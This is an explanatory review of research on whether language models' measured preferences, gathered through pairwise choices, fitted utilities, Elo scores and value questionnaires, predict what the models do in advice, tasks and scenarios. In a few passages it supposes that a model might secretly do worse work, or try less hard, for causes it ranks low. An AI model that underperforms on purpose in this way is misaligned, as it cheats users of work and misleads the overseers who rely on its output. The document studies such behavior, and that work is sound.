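# Do the Measured Preferences of Language Models Predict What They Do?

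## What would it mean for a measured preference to predict behavior?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When asked to choose between two options, a model will usually pick one, and over many questions its picks tend to fall into an order. To measure a model's preferences, researchers give it hundreds or thousands of choices between outcomes, causes, policies or tasks, and condense the answers into a ranking or a set of numbers. "Preference" here means a disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

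Preference rankings matter mainly if they predict what models do beyond answering the questions used to measure them. Models also advise people, do paid work and run for long stretches with tools, and a ranking that predicted their behavior there would be an easily obtained warning sign. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) points to rankings that place people of some nationalities above others, which the models' trainers did not intend. Finding such a ranking doesn't show that the model acts on it, so that has to be tested separately.

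Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They listed 72 entities to which a person might give money. They don't disclose what kind of entities these are, but charities can serve as an example. They showed five models every possible pair from the list and asked which of the two "has the most positive impact on the world". If a model always ranks charity A above charity B, it should presumably name A when a lottery winner asks where to donate. It might also refuse more often to recommend B. If a user promises to give a quiz prize to A, the model might answer the quiz question more carefully than it would for B, and it might try harder at a long hacking exercise that raises money for A. Slama and colleagues tested all four expectations,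 any of which could fail even if the model's ranking stayed the same.

### How researchers ask

The most common format is the pairwise choice, which asks the model to pick one of two options. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose methods many later studies borrow, showed models two descriptions of the state of the world, labeled A and B, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only the letter as an answer. A single answer is unreliable, partly because some models heavily favor the first or the second position regardless of the option in it, so researchers ask in both orders. They also repeat each question, because they mostly run the models at a setting (temperature 1.0) at which the same question can draw different answers. For each pair, they then report how often the model picked one option over the other, such as eight times out of ten.

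The number of questions grows quickly with the number of options, since a list of n options contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 72 entities make 2,556 pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared 144 scenarios, which make 10,296 pairs, and asked about each pair ten times, so one complete set of answers took 102,960 queries. Mazeika and colleagues, who had 500 outcomes, reduced the number of queries by always choosing the next pair they expected to be most informative.

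In a direct ranking, the model sorts a whole list from best to worst in response to one question. This takes little compute, but the list has to be short enough for the model to handle. Slama and colleagues had to cut theirs to 36 entities.

On a rating scale, the model scores one option at a time. *Value Leakage* (2026) has the model rate activities from 0 to 100, using several wordings of the prompt. In one, the user is thinking of doing the activity, and the model rates how much it would like *the user* to do it. In another, the model rates how much it would personally enjoy the activity. A person could easily answer these two questions differently, since someone who dislikes running may still be glad that a friend is going for a run.

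All three formats push the model to answer, but some models refuse. Slama and colleagues got so many refusals in an early version of their experiments that they could not interpret the data. They then made the models begin each reply with a phrase agreeing to comply, and retried each failed question up to 100 times. This produced valid answers in more than 90% of trials for every model and task. The ranking therefore describes a model under pressure to choose, while an ordinary user may get a refusal.

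For the 36 entities tested in both formats, Slama and colleagues compared the order from pairwise choices with the order from direct ranking. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 for a reversed order through 0 for no relation to 1 for an identical order, was 0.91 or 0.92 in all five models. So at least for these entities, the order does not depend much on the format.

### From choices to numbers

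A ranking places A above B but doesn't show by how much. To measure the gap, researchers fit a number to each option, called its elicited utility, so that the model picks options with higher numbers more often. This requires a rule that converts two options' utilities into the probability that the model picks one over the other, and most researchers use one of two such rules.

Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an option as slightly different each time the option comes up. Each time, the utility is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, with mean μi − μj and variance σi² + σj². Option i wins whenever this difference is above zero, and therefore

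P(i over j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Take μi = 1, μj = 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1. The fraction is 1/√2, about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so the model should pick i about 76 times in 100. Halve both standard deviations and the same gap in means gives 92 times in 100. To fit the model, a computer adjusts all the means and spreads until the predicted shares come as close as possible to the observed ones.

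The Bradley–Terry model keeps one number per option, β, and drops the separate spreads:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βi − βj)))

If two options' ratings differ by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the model picks the higher-rated one. The formula uses only the difference, so the zero point can be set anywhere. The forum post *do llms have stable preferences* sets it at the rating of opting out of the task, so every other rating is a comparison with doing nothing.

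Many papers convert these numbers to the Elo scale from chess, which people find more intuitive. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, do this by multiplying β by 400/ln 10, or roughly 174. If two options are d Elo points apart, the model picks the higher one with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is about 64% at 100 points, 76% at 200, 91% at 400 and 97% at 600. Wang and colleagues typically found a gap of more than 600 points between a model's favorite and least favorite types of question.

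Slama and colleagues also report Elo scores, but they calculate them differently. They start every entity at 1500 and update its score once at the end of each round of comparisons, adding 32 points for every win above the number expected by chance and subtracting 32 for every win below it. Each entity meets 71 others per round, so a gap of 600 points between two entities amounts to about 19 more wins out of 71. It doesn't imply that one beats the other 97% of the time, as the same gap would in chess. The study's rank correlations are unaffected, since they use only the order of the scores.

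### Forecasting more of the same, and forecasting something else

In psychology, the predictive validity of a measurement is how well it predicts a separate, relevant behavior, called the criterion. In the charity example, the ranking is the measurement, and the donation advice, the refusals, the quiz answers and the hacking exercise are four different criteria. A ranking therefore has no single predictive validity, and it may predict advice well without predicting effort at all.

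Papers on elicited utilities often report how accurately the utilities predict held-out choices, which resembles predictive validity but is much weaker. Researchers fit the utilities to some of a model's pairwise choices, then count how often the model picked the higher-utility option in the remaining pairs. Zhou and Ackerman did this for seven models and four kinds of outcome, such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices correctly on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and other pieces for a competition whose sponsor would fund one of those outcomes if the model's entry won. Blind judges compared entries written for outcomes that the model ranked high with entries written for outcomes that it ranked low. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the entry for the high-ranked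 outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The two figures don't contradict each other. A held-out question has the same wording, answer format and options as the questions used in the fit, and only the pairing of options is new, so the utilities will predict the answer well if the model follows any consistent rule. A control experiment by Slama and colleagues illustrates this. They asked the five models to put the entities in alphabetical order, once pair by pair and once as a list. The two orders correlated at ρ of at least 0.999 in every model, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for the value rankings, but this doesn't show that the models care about alphabetical order. The control showed, as intended, that the models can follow ranking instructions and that the value rankings don't just reflect alphabetical order (the two correlated at only 0.06 to 0.09). It also means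 that coherence by itself is weak evidence of a preference that affects behavior.

Held-out accuracy is still useful as a first check. A preference order that changed with every round of questions could hardly predict anything else, and Zhou and Ackerman would not have gone on to the writing tasks if their fits had scored below 85%.

A test of whether a measured preference predicts behavior has to keep the preference questions separate from the behavior. A model generates each reply from everything in the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If it has just said that it values caution and then plays a card game in the same conversation, it may play cautiously because that answer is still in its context, an effect called context priming. Slama and colleagues avoid this with a separate-session test, which asks the preference questions in one conversation and measures the behavior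 in another, with no shared context. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, regard this as the test that matters for deployment, because a deployed model rarely has its questionnaire answers in its context.

### One model's favorites, or differences between models

Correlations also differ in what the researchers correlate. Slama and colleagues compute a separate correlation for each model, and each data point pairs an entity's place in the model's ranking with how the model treated that entity. The result shows whether that one model treats its favorites differently from the rest.

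In other studies, each data point is a whole model. Wang and colleagues measured how much more readily each of 20 models picks the shorter version of a task when the task is tedious than when it is creative. Among the nine models that always reason before they answer, this aversion to tedium correlated at 0.83 with a general index of capability. The result shows which models have more of the trait, but not whether a given model's own ranking of tasks predicts what it does with each of them. Slama and colleagues make the same point about a 2025 study by Chiu and colleagues, who linked models' value priorities to their results on an outside safety benchmark. They note that the link holds between models, but that nobody had yet shown it within a single model.

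A measured preference can predict behavior across models without predicting it within any one model. For example, one model might rate every charity highly and work hard on every task, while another rates every charity low and works carelessly. Higher ratings then go with better work across the two models, but neither model puts more effort into its favorite charity than its least favorite. The correlation across models might be useful to a company choosing between them. Someone worried that a model secretly does worse work for causes it ranks low needs to know whether that model's effort varies with its own ratings, which the correlation across models doesn't show.

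Kocielnik and colleagues instead run each model under 54 conditions, varying the temperature, random seed, instructions and questionnaire version, and test whether changes in its self-description correlate with changes in its behavior. A model could fail this test simply because its self-description barely changed.

### What "revealed preference" refers to

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do. This distinction is harder to make for language models, because answering a question is itself something the model does. Mazeika and colleagues classify their pairwise questions as measuring stated preferences. Other researchers use "revealed preference" for at least three different things, so readers can't assess a claim that stated and revealed preferences diverge without knowing which of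 these was measured.

Some researchers use "behavior" to mean the action a model picks in a situation they describe to it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, who first asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then told them that they controlled a trolley heading for five people and asked whether to switch the track. Gu and colleagues count the second answer as a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that it is still hypothetical, since no model had reason to think it was steering a trolley. The objection seems right, because both questions are about imaginary events. A mismatch between the two answers does show that a model applies its principles unevenly, which is worth knowing.

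Wang and colleagues reserve the term for a consequential choice, one that the model must then carry out. In their experiments, the model names its choice on the first line of its reply and then does it. For example, it might choose between converting 40 temperatures to Celsius and converting 80, and then it has to convert them. They compare this with economic experiments that pay participants according to what they choose, so that an untruthful answer costs them something. In one of their three experiments, on tasks from various occupations, they cut the work off after 300 tokens (a couple of hundred words), although the model could not have known this when it chose. A more serious doubt is that the comparison with payment holds only if the prospect of doing the work affects what the model writes on the first line. Giving a model the same pairs of options with and without the work attached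 would show whether it does.

The third usage is the inferred preference, a weight that researchers estimate from a series of decisions without asking the model what it prefers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models short medical cases. For each case, the model had to say whether the patient was ill or defer the decision. In a separate query, they asked the model how likely the illness was. From the model's stated probabilities and its decisions, they estimated the costs it behaved as if it were trying to avoid: cFP for a false alarm, cFN for a missed illness, and a third cost for deferring.

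Suppose a model puts the chance of illness at 30% and diagnoses illness anyway. The expected cost of that diagnosis is 0.7 × cFP, and the expected cost of the opposite diagnosis is 0.3 × cFN. If the model picks the action with the lower expected cost, it must be treating a missed illness as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it had put the chance at 70%, the same diagnosis would have been compatible with any ratio above 0.43, so the researchers need to know the model's belief as well as its decision. Real decisions are noisy, so Yamin and colleagues fit the costs to many cases at once with a formula that extends the Bradley–Terry rule to three actions. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful, for the same reason that only the gaps between utilities are.

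*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the method to games. The researchers estimate how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and an environmental outcome. They fit these weights only to answers from elicitation tasks, then compare the outcomes the weights imply with those the models produce in play. They make this comparison only for the final round of each game, when there are no later decisions to plan for, so a wrong guess about how far ahead a model plans cannot distort the prediction.

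An inferred preference doesn't rely on the model's description of itself, but it does depend on the researchers' list of what could matter. If a model diagnoses illness because the word "pain" appears in the case, the fit will still produce a cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues therefore check how often the model's decisions match those implied by its estimated costs and stated beliefs. They also test whether the estimated costs predict what happens when a prompt changes the model's beliefs or goals.

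### How well people predict themselves

A correlation can only be judged high or low by comparison, usually with people, whose answers also predict their behavior imperfectly. The best evidence on people comes from research on the theory of planned behavior. According to this theory, a person's attitude, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control shape their intentions, which then guide their behavior. In *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, Armitage and Conner (2001) pooled 185 independent studies and found that intentions correlated with behavior at about 0.47, the figure Kocielnik and colleagues use as their human benchmark.

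If the strength of people's intention to exercise and the amount they exercise both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.47, about 66 in 100 people with stronger intentions than the median will also exercise more than the median person. Guessing would be right for 50. At a correlation of 0.20 the number is 56, and at 0.95 it is 90.

Even 0.47 may be a slight overestimate, because in many of the studies the participants reported their own behavior. Armitage and Conner found that the theory explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behavior (a correlation of 0.56) and 21% of the variation in behavior that someone observed or recorded (0.46). They also cite a study of tax evasion in which people's attitudes matched what they said about their tax returns but did not match the official documents at all. Researchers who study language models can nearly always observe the behavior itself,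 so the lower figures are the fairer comparison. Prediction also depends on what people are asked. In an earlier review that Armitage and Conner discuss, asking people how likely they were to do something predicted behavior better (0.57) than asking what they intended to do (0.49).

Broad personality traits predict behavior less well. Macmillan's *The Social–Cognitive Approach* recounts how, in 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of studies that compared personality scores with behavior, for example by testing whether people who score as introverts spend more time alone. His review started a long dispute over whether traits matter. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, critics claimed that correlations between traits and behavior "seldom exceed .30, or at most .40". Kocielnik and colleagues write that meta-analyses rarely find a correlation above 0.20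 between a trait and a specific behavior. So if a personality questionnaire fails to predict what a language model does, the failure may be due as much to the limits of such questionnaires as to the model.

Economists have studied a different kind of gap, between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three when no money changed hands. The size of the gap depends on the goods and the method. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, report an average gap of 21%. Such a gap need not lower the correlation between stated and actual amounts. If three people say they would give 30, 60 and 90 dollars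 and then give 10, 20 and 30, they all exaggerate threefold, but their answers still perfectly predict who gives more. Similarly, a model could overstate how much it cares about everything and still have a ranking with excellent predictive validity, or it could avoid overstating and have a ranking that predicts its behavior poorly.

The human figures are a rough guide but a poor pass mark for language models. The 0.47 correlation describes differences between people, while most of the correlations for language models describe differences between items or settings within one model. Researchers can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times and average the answers, which removes noise that studies of human volunteers can't. In the study by Slama and colleagues, each entity's score is based on 355 comparisons. Under those conditions, a correlation of 0.47 within one model would be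 a weaker result than the same correlation across people.

### Matching the measure to the behavior

Early research found that people's attitudes often predicted their conduct poorly. Armitage and Christian, in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, trace how this led psychologists to look for conditions under which prediction improves. In a 1977 review, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein set out the principle that a measure predicts best when it matches the behavior in target, action, context and time. For example, to forecast whether people will take their bottles to the recycling point this week, it is much better to ask whether they intend to than to ask how they feel about the environment.

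Kocielnik and colleagues apply this to language models. On a standard personality item, the model reports whether it sees itself as "someone who is cautious". On their matched item, it reports whether it intends to "flip cards carefully" when making risky decisions in a particular card game. The matched item specifies the target, the action and the setting, so it leaves the model (or a person) much less to interpret.

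The same four points apply to the charity ranking. When the lottery winner asks for advice, the target is the same pair of entities, the action is still to name one of them, and the context is still a short question with a short answer. Ajzen and Fishbein would expect a strong correlation there. When the model answers a reading question so that the user can donate the prize, the entity is a background detail, and the action is to judge whether a statement about a passage is true. In the hacking exercise, the entity is mentioned at the start, before many steps of unrelated work. Their principle implies that the correlation will shrink from the first task to the third, even if the model has a real preference throughout.

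A strong correlation between measured preferences and behavior is harder to interpret than a weak one, because researchers can raise the correlation almost at will by making the test of behavior more like the question that measured the preference. Eventually they are asking the same question twice in different words. "Which of these does the most good?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, since a sensible adviser would use the answer to the first to answer the second, whatever it preferred. A high correlation between the answers suggests that the measurement is consistent, but it adds little evidence about what the model does. The evidence is more valuable when the behavior less closely resembles the format of the original question. The smallest such change is to drop the two options and let the model answer in its own words.

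## Do forced choices predict open-ended decisions?

Mazeika and colleagues claimed that language models have coherent preferences and act on them. They wrote in a diagram near the start of their paper that "AI outputs are shaped by utility maximization". Nearly all of their evidence concerns whether a model's pairwise choices are consistent with each other, but in one experiment they let the model answer in its own words instead of choosing between two options.

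### The utility-maximization test

The researchers take a set of options, such as the paintings in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and fit a utility to each one from the model's forced pairwise choices. They then ask the model an open question about the same options, such as which one painting it would save from a fire, and it replies in free text. The utility-maximization score is the share of questions on which the model names the option with the highest fitted utility.

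The largest models scored just over 60%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, scored 36.6%. Scores rose with general ability, correlating at 0.87 across models with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that as models grow, they "increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions". The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024.

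It's hard to tell whether 60% is a lot. A model guessing at random would score 50% if each question had two plausible answers, but only 10% if each had ten. The description of the test doesn't give the number of options per question or the number of questions. A model could also follow its utilities faithfully and still score well below 100%, because the fitted utilities describe noisy choices. Suppose three paintings have Bradley–Terry ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the model's free answers follow the same rule, extended to three options. The model will then name the top painting only 51% of the time. A better test would compare the model's score with the score that the fitted utilities predict.

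The same problem affects the trend with ability. Larger models make more decisive pairwise choices, and Mazeika and colleagues report that this decisiveness correlates with MMLU at 0.87 too. When the gaps between options widen, the top option wins more often in any format. The score would therefore rise with model size even if the link between forced choices and free answers were equally strong in small and large models.

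The test also doesn't justify the word "use" in their conclusion. The forced choices and the free answer could favor the same painting for some other reason, such as the model knowing which painting is the most famous. One way to look for a causal link is to change the forced choices and see whether the free answers change too. Mazeika and colleagues did something close to this when they retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. On held-out questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its utility-maximization score, presumably measured against its new utilities, fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%, which they take as a sign that the model still used its utilities. That would be good evidence if the retraining had changed which option ranked first in many of the open questions. They don't report how often it did, and training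 on other choices may have left a preference between two paintings unchanged.

Even a perfect score would be a modest result, because the test closely resembles the forced choices used to measure the preferences. The model still answers a short hypothetical question about the same options by naming one of them. The test is harder than predicting held-out pairs, because the model has to come up with the options itself and can answer with more than a letter. But no painting is at risk, and nothing in the question suggests that one is. Mazeika and colleagues describe such questions as "real-world–style scenarios", but they resemble real decisions only in style.

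### What a fitted exchange rate means

The most widely repeated result from the same study is a set of exchange rates between human lives. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o values one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. They offered the model pairs of outcomes involving different numbers of people from different countries, fitted a utility to each outcome, and then drew a curve for each country:

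U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives, a is how steeply utility rises with that number, and b is the country's starting level. The exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. If both have the same slope a, the number of American lives that equals one Japanese life is

exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a)

A rate of 10 therefore corresponds to a gap between the starting levels of 2.3 times the slope a, or 1.15 if the slope is 0.5. If the slope were 0.25, the same gap would produce a rate of about 100. So a large exchange rate can mean that nationality has a large effect on a model's preferences, or that the number of lives has very little. Most people wouldn't take the headline to mean the second, though that would also be a strange way to value lives.

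Critics objected early on that the fitted ratio doesn't establish what the model would do. A reader who hears that a model trades ten American lives for one Japanese life will expect its advice to favor Japan heavily when it is asked how to divide vaccine doses between the two countries. The reader will also expect it to count one life saved in Japan as much as ten saved in America when it compares two charities. The study didn't test this, though researchers could easily do so by giving a model such a task and changing only the nationalities.

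The prompt is also somewhat ambiguous. It says that the two options "describe observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer, but it doesn't say that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model might treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, in which case its answer would also depend on what it already assumes about each country. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a more general version of this problem in their limitations section. For example, a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to hearing that it has been. They say they found little distortion in practice.

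Their main evidence that the utilities don't just reflect the wording of the questions is a series of robustness checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, replaced the labels A and B, and placed the questions after long records of software work. The utilities stayed strongly correlated throughout. This makes it unlikely that the overall order is noise, but it's weaker evidence that the exchange rates are reliable. A small shift in the gap between two countries hardly affects a correlation over a long and varied list of outcomes, but the exponential in the formula can turn it into a large change in the rate. In all of these checks, the model still had to pick one of two options.

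Despite these doubts, Arctotherium applied a similar method to more models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. An introduction to that post points readers to criticisms of the original work. Repeating the method can show whether other models give similar answers to the same kind of question, but answering the objection about behavior requires a different experiment.

### Adding a neutral option

The two-option format also prevents a model from answering that lives in different countries count equally, as many people would. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of this restriction by having GPT-4o compare lives from different countries on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant that both counted equally, and then on a four-point scale without the midpoint. The model consistently chose the midpoint when it was available, but favored some countries over others when it was removed,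 much as in the original study.

Mazeika and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the simplest version of the explanation that GPT-4o is indifferent and the forced format creates a preference. They found that indifferent models tend to pick the same letter whatever it stands for. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked option A in both orders. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car. Averaging over the two orders turns always picking A into a 50–50 split, which is treated as indifference when the utilities are fitted. If GPT-4o had simply been indifferent in this way between countries, the exchange rates should have come out near 1.

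So there is probably some real tilt, even if a model shows it only when it can't say "equal". *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of which films models prefer, argues for trusting the forced answer because developers train models to hedge when asked for value judgments, and a pairwise choice gets past the hedging. If that is right, a neutral answer may only reflect this training. But the data are equally compatible with the opposite reading, that the model mostly does treat the lives as equal and the forced format magnifies a faint association that would never affect any other decision.

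Predicting behavior may not require settling this, because the better measure depends on whether the model can stay neutral in the situation of interest. An adviser dividing an aid budget can split it evenly, so the five-point scale looks like the better guide there. A system that has to give the only free hospital bed to one of two patients can't split anything, so the forced choice might predict its decision better. Researchers usually report one ranking without saying which of these situations it is supposed to describe.

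Neutral answers are also common outside questions about lives. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for their stated preferences, and between 48.2% and 100% of each model's replies were neutral. The researchers then removed the neutral replies because so many ties would have prevented them from calculating a rank correlation. This is a sensible way to obtain a ranking, but it uses at most about half of a model's replies and can't produce a ranking for a model that is always neutral.

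### Surveys with and without answer options

Researchers had run into the same difficulty with political questionnaires. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a popular set of political propositions with fixed answer options. Most of the earlier studies it reviewed had forced models to choose one of the options. Models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced to choose. Their answers also changed depending on which instruction was used to force a choice and how the propositions were paraphrased, and changed again when the models could respond at length, as they would to an ordinary user.

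Newer, much more capable models still have this problem. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave a political questionnaire to eight open-weight models in 14 languages, eliciting answers in three ways. The language, the wording of the instructions and the answer format all shifted most of the models' scores. Letting Qwen models reason before answering moved their economic scores to the left. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, likewise found that results on the World Values Survey, which measures people's values across countries, depended significantly on whether the model answered directly or reasoned first.

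These results suggest that part of the gap between forced and free answers has little to do with the options themselves. A prompt that allows only a letter also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning, which a free answer usually includes, so switching formats changes both the options and the reasoning. To separate the two effects, researchers could let the model reason at length and then make it choose a letter. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers and sampling dozens of answers to each question.

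*GYROval* (2026) summarizes studies with mixed results, and not all of them find a large gap between forced-choice and open-ended answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers drifted towards random after correcting for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that effects on cultural alignment (how well a model's answers match a given culture's values) grew stronger without fixed options. Moore and colleagues found the two formats fairly consistent. The drift towards random can't be true of all models and questions, because Mazeika and colleagues also corrected for order, and GPT-4o's fitted utilities still predicted 92.0% of its held-out choices, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

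Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers read the forced answer. One method ignores the written reply and takes the option letter with the highest probability of being the model's first word. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites 2024 work by Wang and colleagues showing that this letter often differs from the answer the model writes. The mismatch was larger in models that followed instructions less well, and the written answers changed less when the researchers reordered the options. A study that uses first-word probabilities from a model that follows instructions poorly can therefore find a gap between forced and open-ended answers that a study of written answers from a better model would not.

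Free answers have to be scored, which is easy when a reply to the museum fire question names a painting but harder when the reply is a long discussion of immigration. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, has three language models from different parts of the world rate how far each free response agrees with a statement. When the researchers tried rating responses by hand, the exact degree of agreement was sometimes ambiguous, so they score only its direction, and they count a response as authoritarian only if all three models classify it that way. This guards against one model's bias, but it can leave mildly authoritarian answers uncounted. *D2VBench* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for assigning each free response to one of two opposing reference answers, which reintroduces a forced choice at the scoring stage.

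### When two values conflict

*Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2025) found that models' value rankings differ in a consistent direction between multiple-choice questions and open-ended replies. Liu and colleagues had a language model write scenarios in which two values from a list conflict, such as a user's autonomy and the avoidance of harm. They gave the tested model each conflict as a multiple-choice question. They also had a language model write the message a user in that situation might send, let the tested model reply freely, and judged which value the reply served. They then ranked the values separately for each format.

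The two rankings differed systematically. In open-ended replies, models moved away from protective values such as harmlessness and towards personal values such as user autonomy. Someone relying on the multiple-choice ranking would therefore expect the models to be more cautious with users than they are. This bias matters more than random disagreement would, because averaging the answers to more questions wouldn't remove it.

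A likely reason is that the multiple-choice question spells out the dilemma. It puts both actions side by side, so the model can easily see which one is responsible. The user's message just asks for help, so the model has to notice the conflict before it can weigh the two actions. *GYROval* similarly suggests that answers to value questionnaires are more consistent than behavior on everyday queries because explicit wording lets a model recognize what is being measured and give the socially desirable answer. Either way, the model may apply the same values in both formats and still act differently, because only the explicit format draws its attention to the conflict.

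When forced and free answers agree, that's good evidence that the preference isn't produced by the letters labeling the options, their order or the lack of a neutral answer. It's much weaker evidence that the preference guides what the model does. In the museum test, both formats openly ask the model for its favorite. In Liu and colleagues' open-ended test, the user asks for help, and the model's priorities show only in how it responds. That is much closer to ordinary use, and the forced choices differed from the model's responses in a predictable direction.

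## Do stated values match choices in concrete situations?

A model's statement that it values honesty doesn't settle whether it would report honestly if doing so would end a promising medical trial. Several research groups have tested how well a model's stated values predict its scenario choices, which are the actions it picks in hypothetical situations.

### A value and two actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) used 56 values listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as loyalty, creativity and social power. It combined 12 countries with 11 topics to get 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or politics in Germany. For every value in every setting, a language model wrote one action expressing the value and one rejecting it, for a total of 14,784 actions. The tested models then did two separate tasks. In the first, a model answered as if it came from the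 country in question and rated how much it agreed with the value. In the second, it chose between the two actions. The study used eight wordings of each task and averaged the answers.

They compared the two sets of answers in three ways. The alignment distance is the average gap between the stated score and the action score, so it takes the strength of the answers into account. The alignment ranking sorts the 56 values by this distance within one setting, which shows where words and actions differ most. For GPT-4o-mini, "choosing own goals" had the widest gap of all in the Philippines and a small one in the United States. The alignment rate, their main measure, reduces every answer to "agree" or "disagree" and calculates an F1 score:

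F1 = 2 × (values rejected in both tasks) / (values rejected in the first task + values rejected in the second)

The average rate ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and Shen and colleagues conclude that stated values align poorly with actions. But in the same data, statements and actions differed in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs.

Both figures can be right because models accept most values. Suppose a model rejects 20 of 100 values when asked, and picks the rejecting action for 20 values, 12 of which are the same. Its statements and actions match in 84 of 100 cases, but its F1 is only 2 × 12/40, or 0.6. If the two sets of rejections were unrelated, about four values would overlap, and F1 would be 0.2. Shen and colleagues put chance at about 0.3 for their data, so 0.56 is well above it, and most models' stated values carry some information about which action they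 will pick. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the exception. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it rejected the value and then chose the action that expresses it, which suggests that it picked such actions almost regardless of what it had stated.

Some of the mismatches are also debatable. When the setting was work in India, one model rejected "social power", defined as control over others and dominance, but then picked an action in which a manager makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. The study counts this as a gap, but a person could dislike dominance and still think that managers should do these things. Twenty-seven people from nine of the countries checked a sample of 90 actions and judged that 88% correctly expressed the intended attitude to the value. Faulty items could therefore account for a noticeable part of the 14% to 19% mismatch rate.

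Choosing between two ready-made actions is also restrictive, so Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) let models write their own advice in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. For each of 4,941 dilemmas, the model stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten broad values. It then wrote the advice, and a second model judged which values the advice encouraged. The F1 score for agreement between the stated and judged values, averaged over the three possible answers, was between 0.44 and 0.48 for four models, against about 0.30 for random labels. When the models had to reason through four steps before replying, F1 fell for three of the four and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

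The link is again real but modest. The true link is probably stronger, because the judge agreed only moderately well with human readers (Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scoring also treats a value that never comes up as neutral, so a model that endorses benevolence and then gives sound mortgage advice is scored as a mismatch, even though it did nothing unkind.

### The same test with people

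Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested both language models and people in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions for each request, one for each broad Schwartz value. They arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options, each expressing a different value. Ten models answered the questions and completed a standard 40-item values questionnaire. Fifty-five Americans also completed the questionnaire and answered a sample of about 110 questions each, and 47 of them passed enough attention checks to be included.

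The researchers then correlated the questionnaire score for each value with how often the respondent picked actions expressing it. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Models do poorly on this test, but with only ten values to correlate, the difference is too small to show that they do worse than people.

More surprisingly, the models made almost identical choices. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, whether their developers were American or Chinese, while pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues attribute this to training that gives all models the same values. But the average human choices also correlated with the models' choices at 0.99, which suggests that some options were simply better advice. In one scenario, a mother is upset that her ex-partner plans to take their three-year-old to his new girlfriend's house without consulting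 her. She could insist on being consulted, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on the fun the child will have, or remind him of the family's traditions. Most sensible advisers would suggest the meeting, whatever they think of tradition or power. If many of the questions are like this, the results mainly show which values tend to produce good advice, and a weak correlation with the questionnaire doesn't show that models ignore their values.

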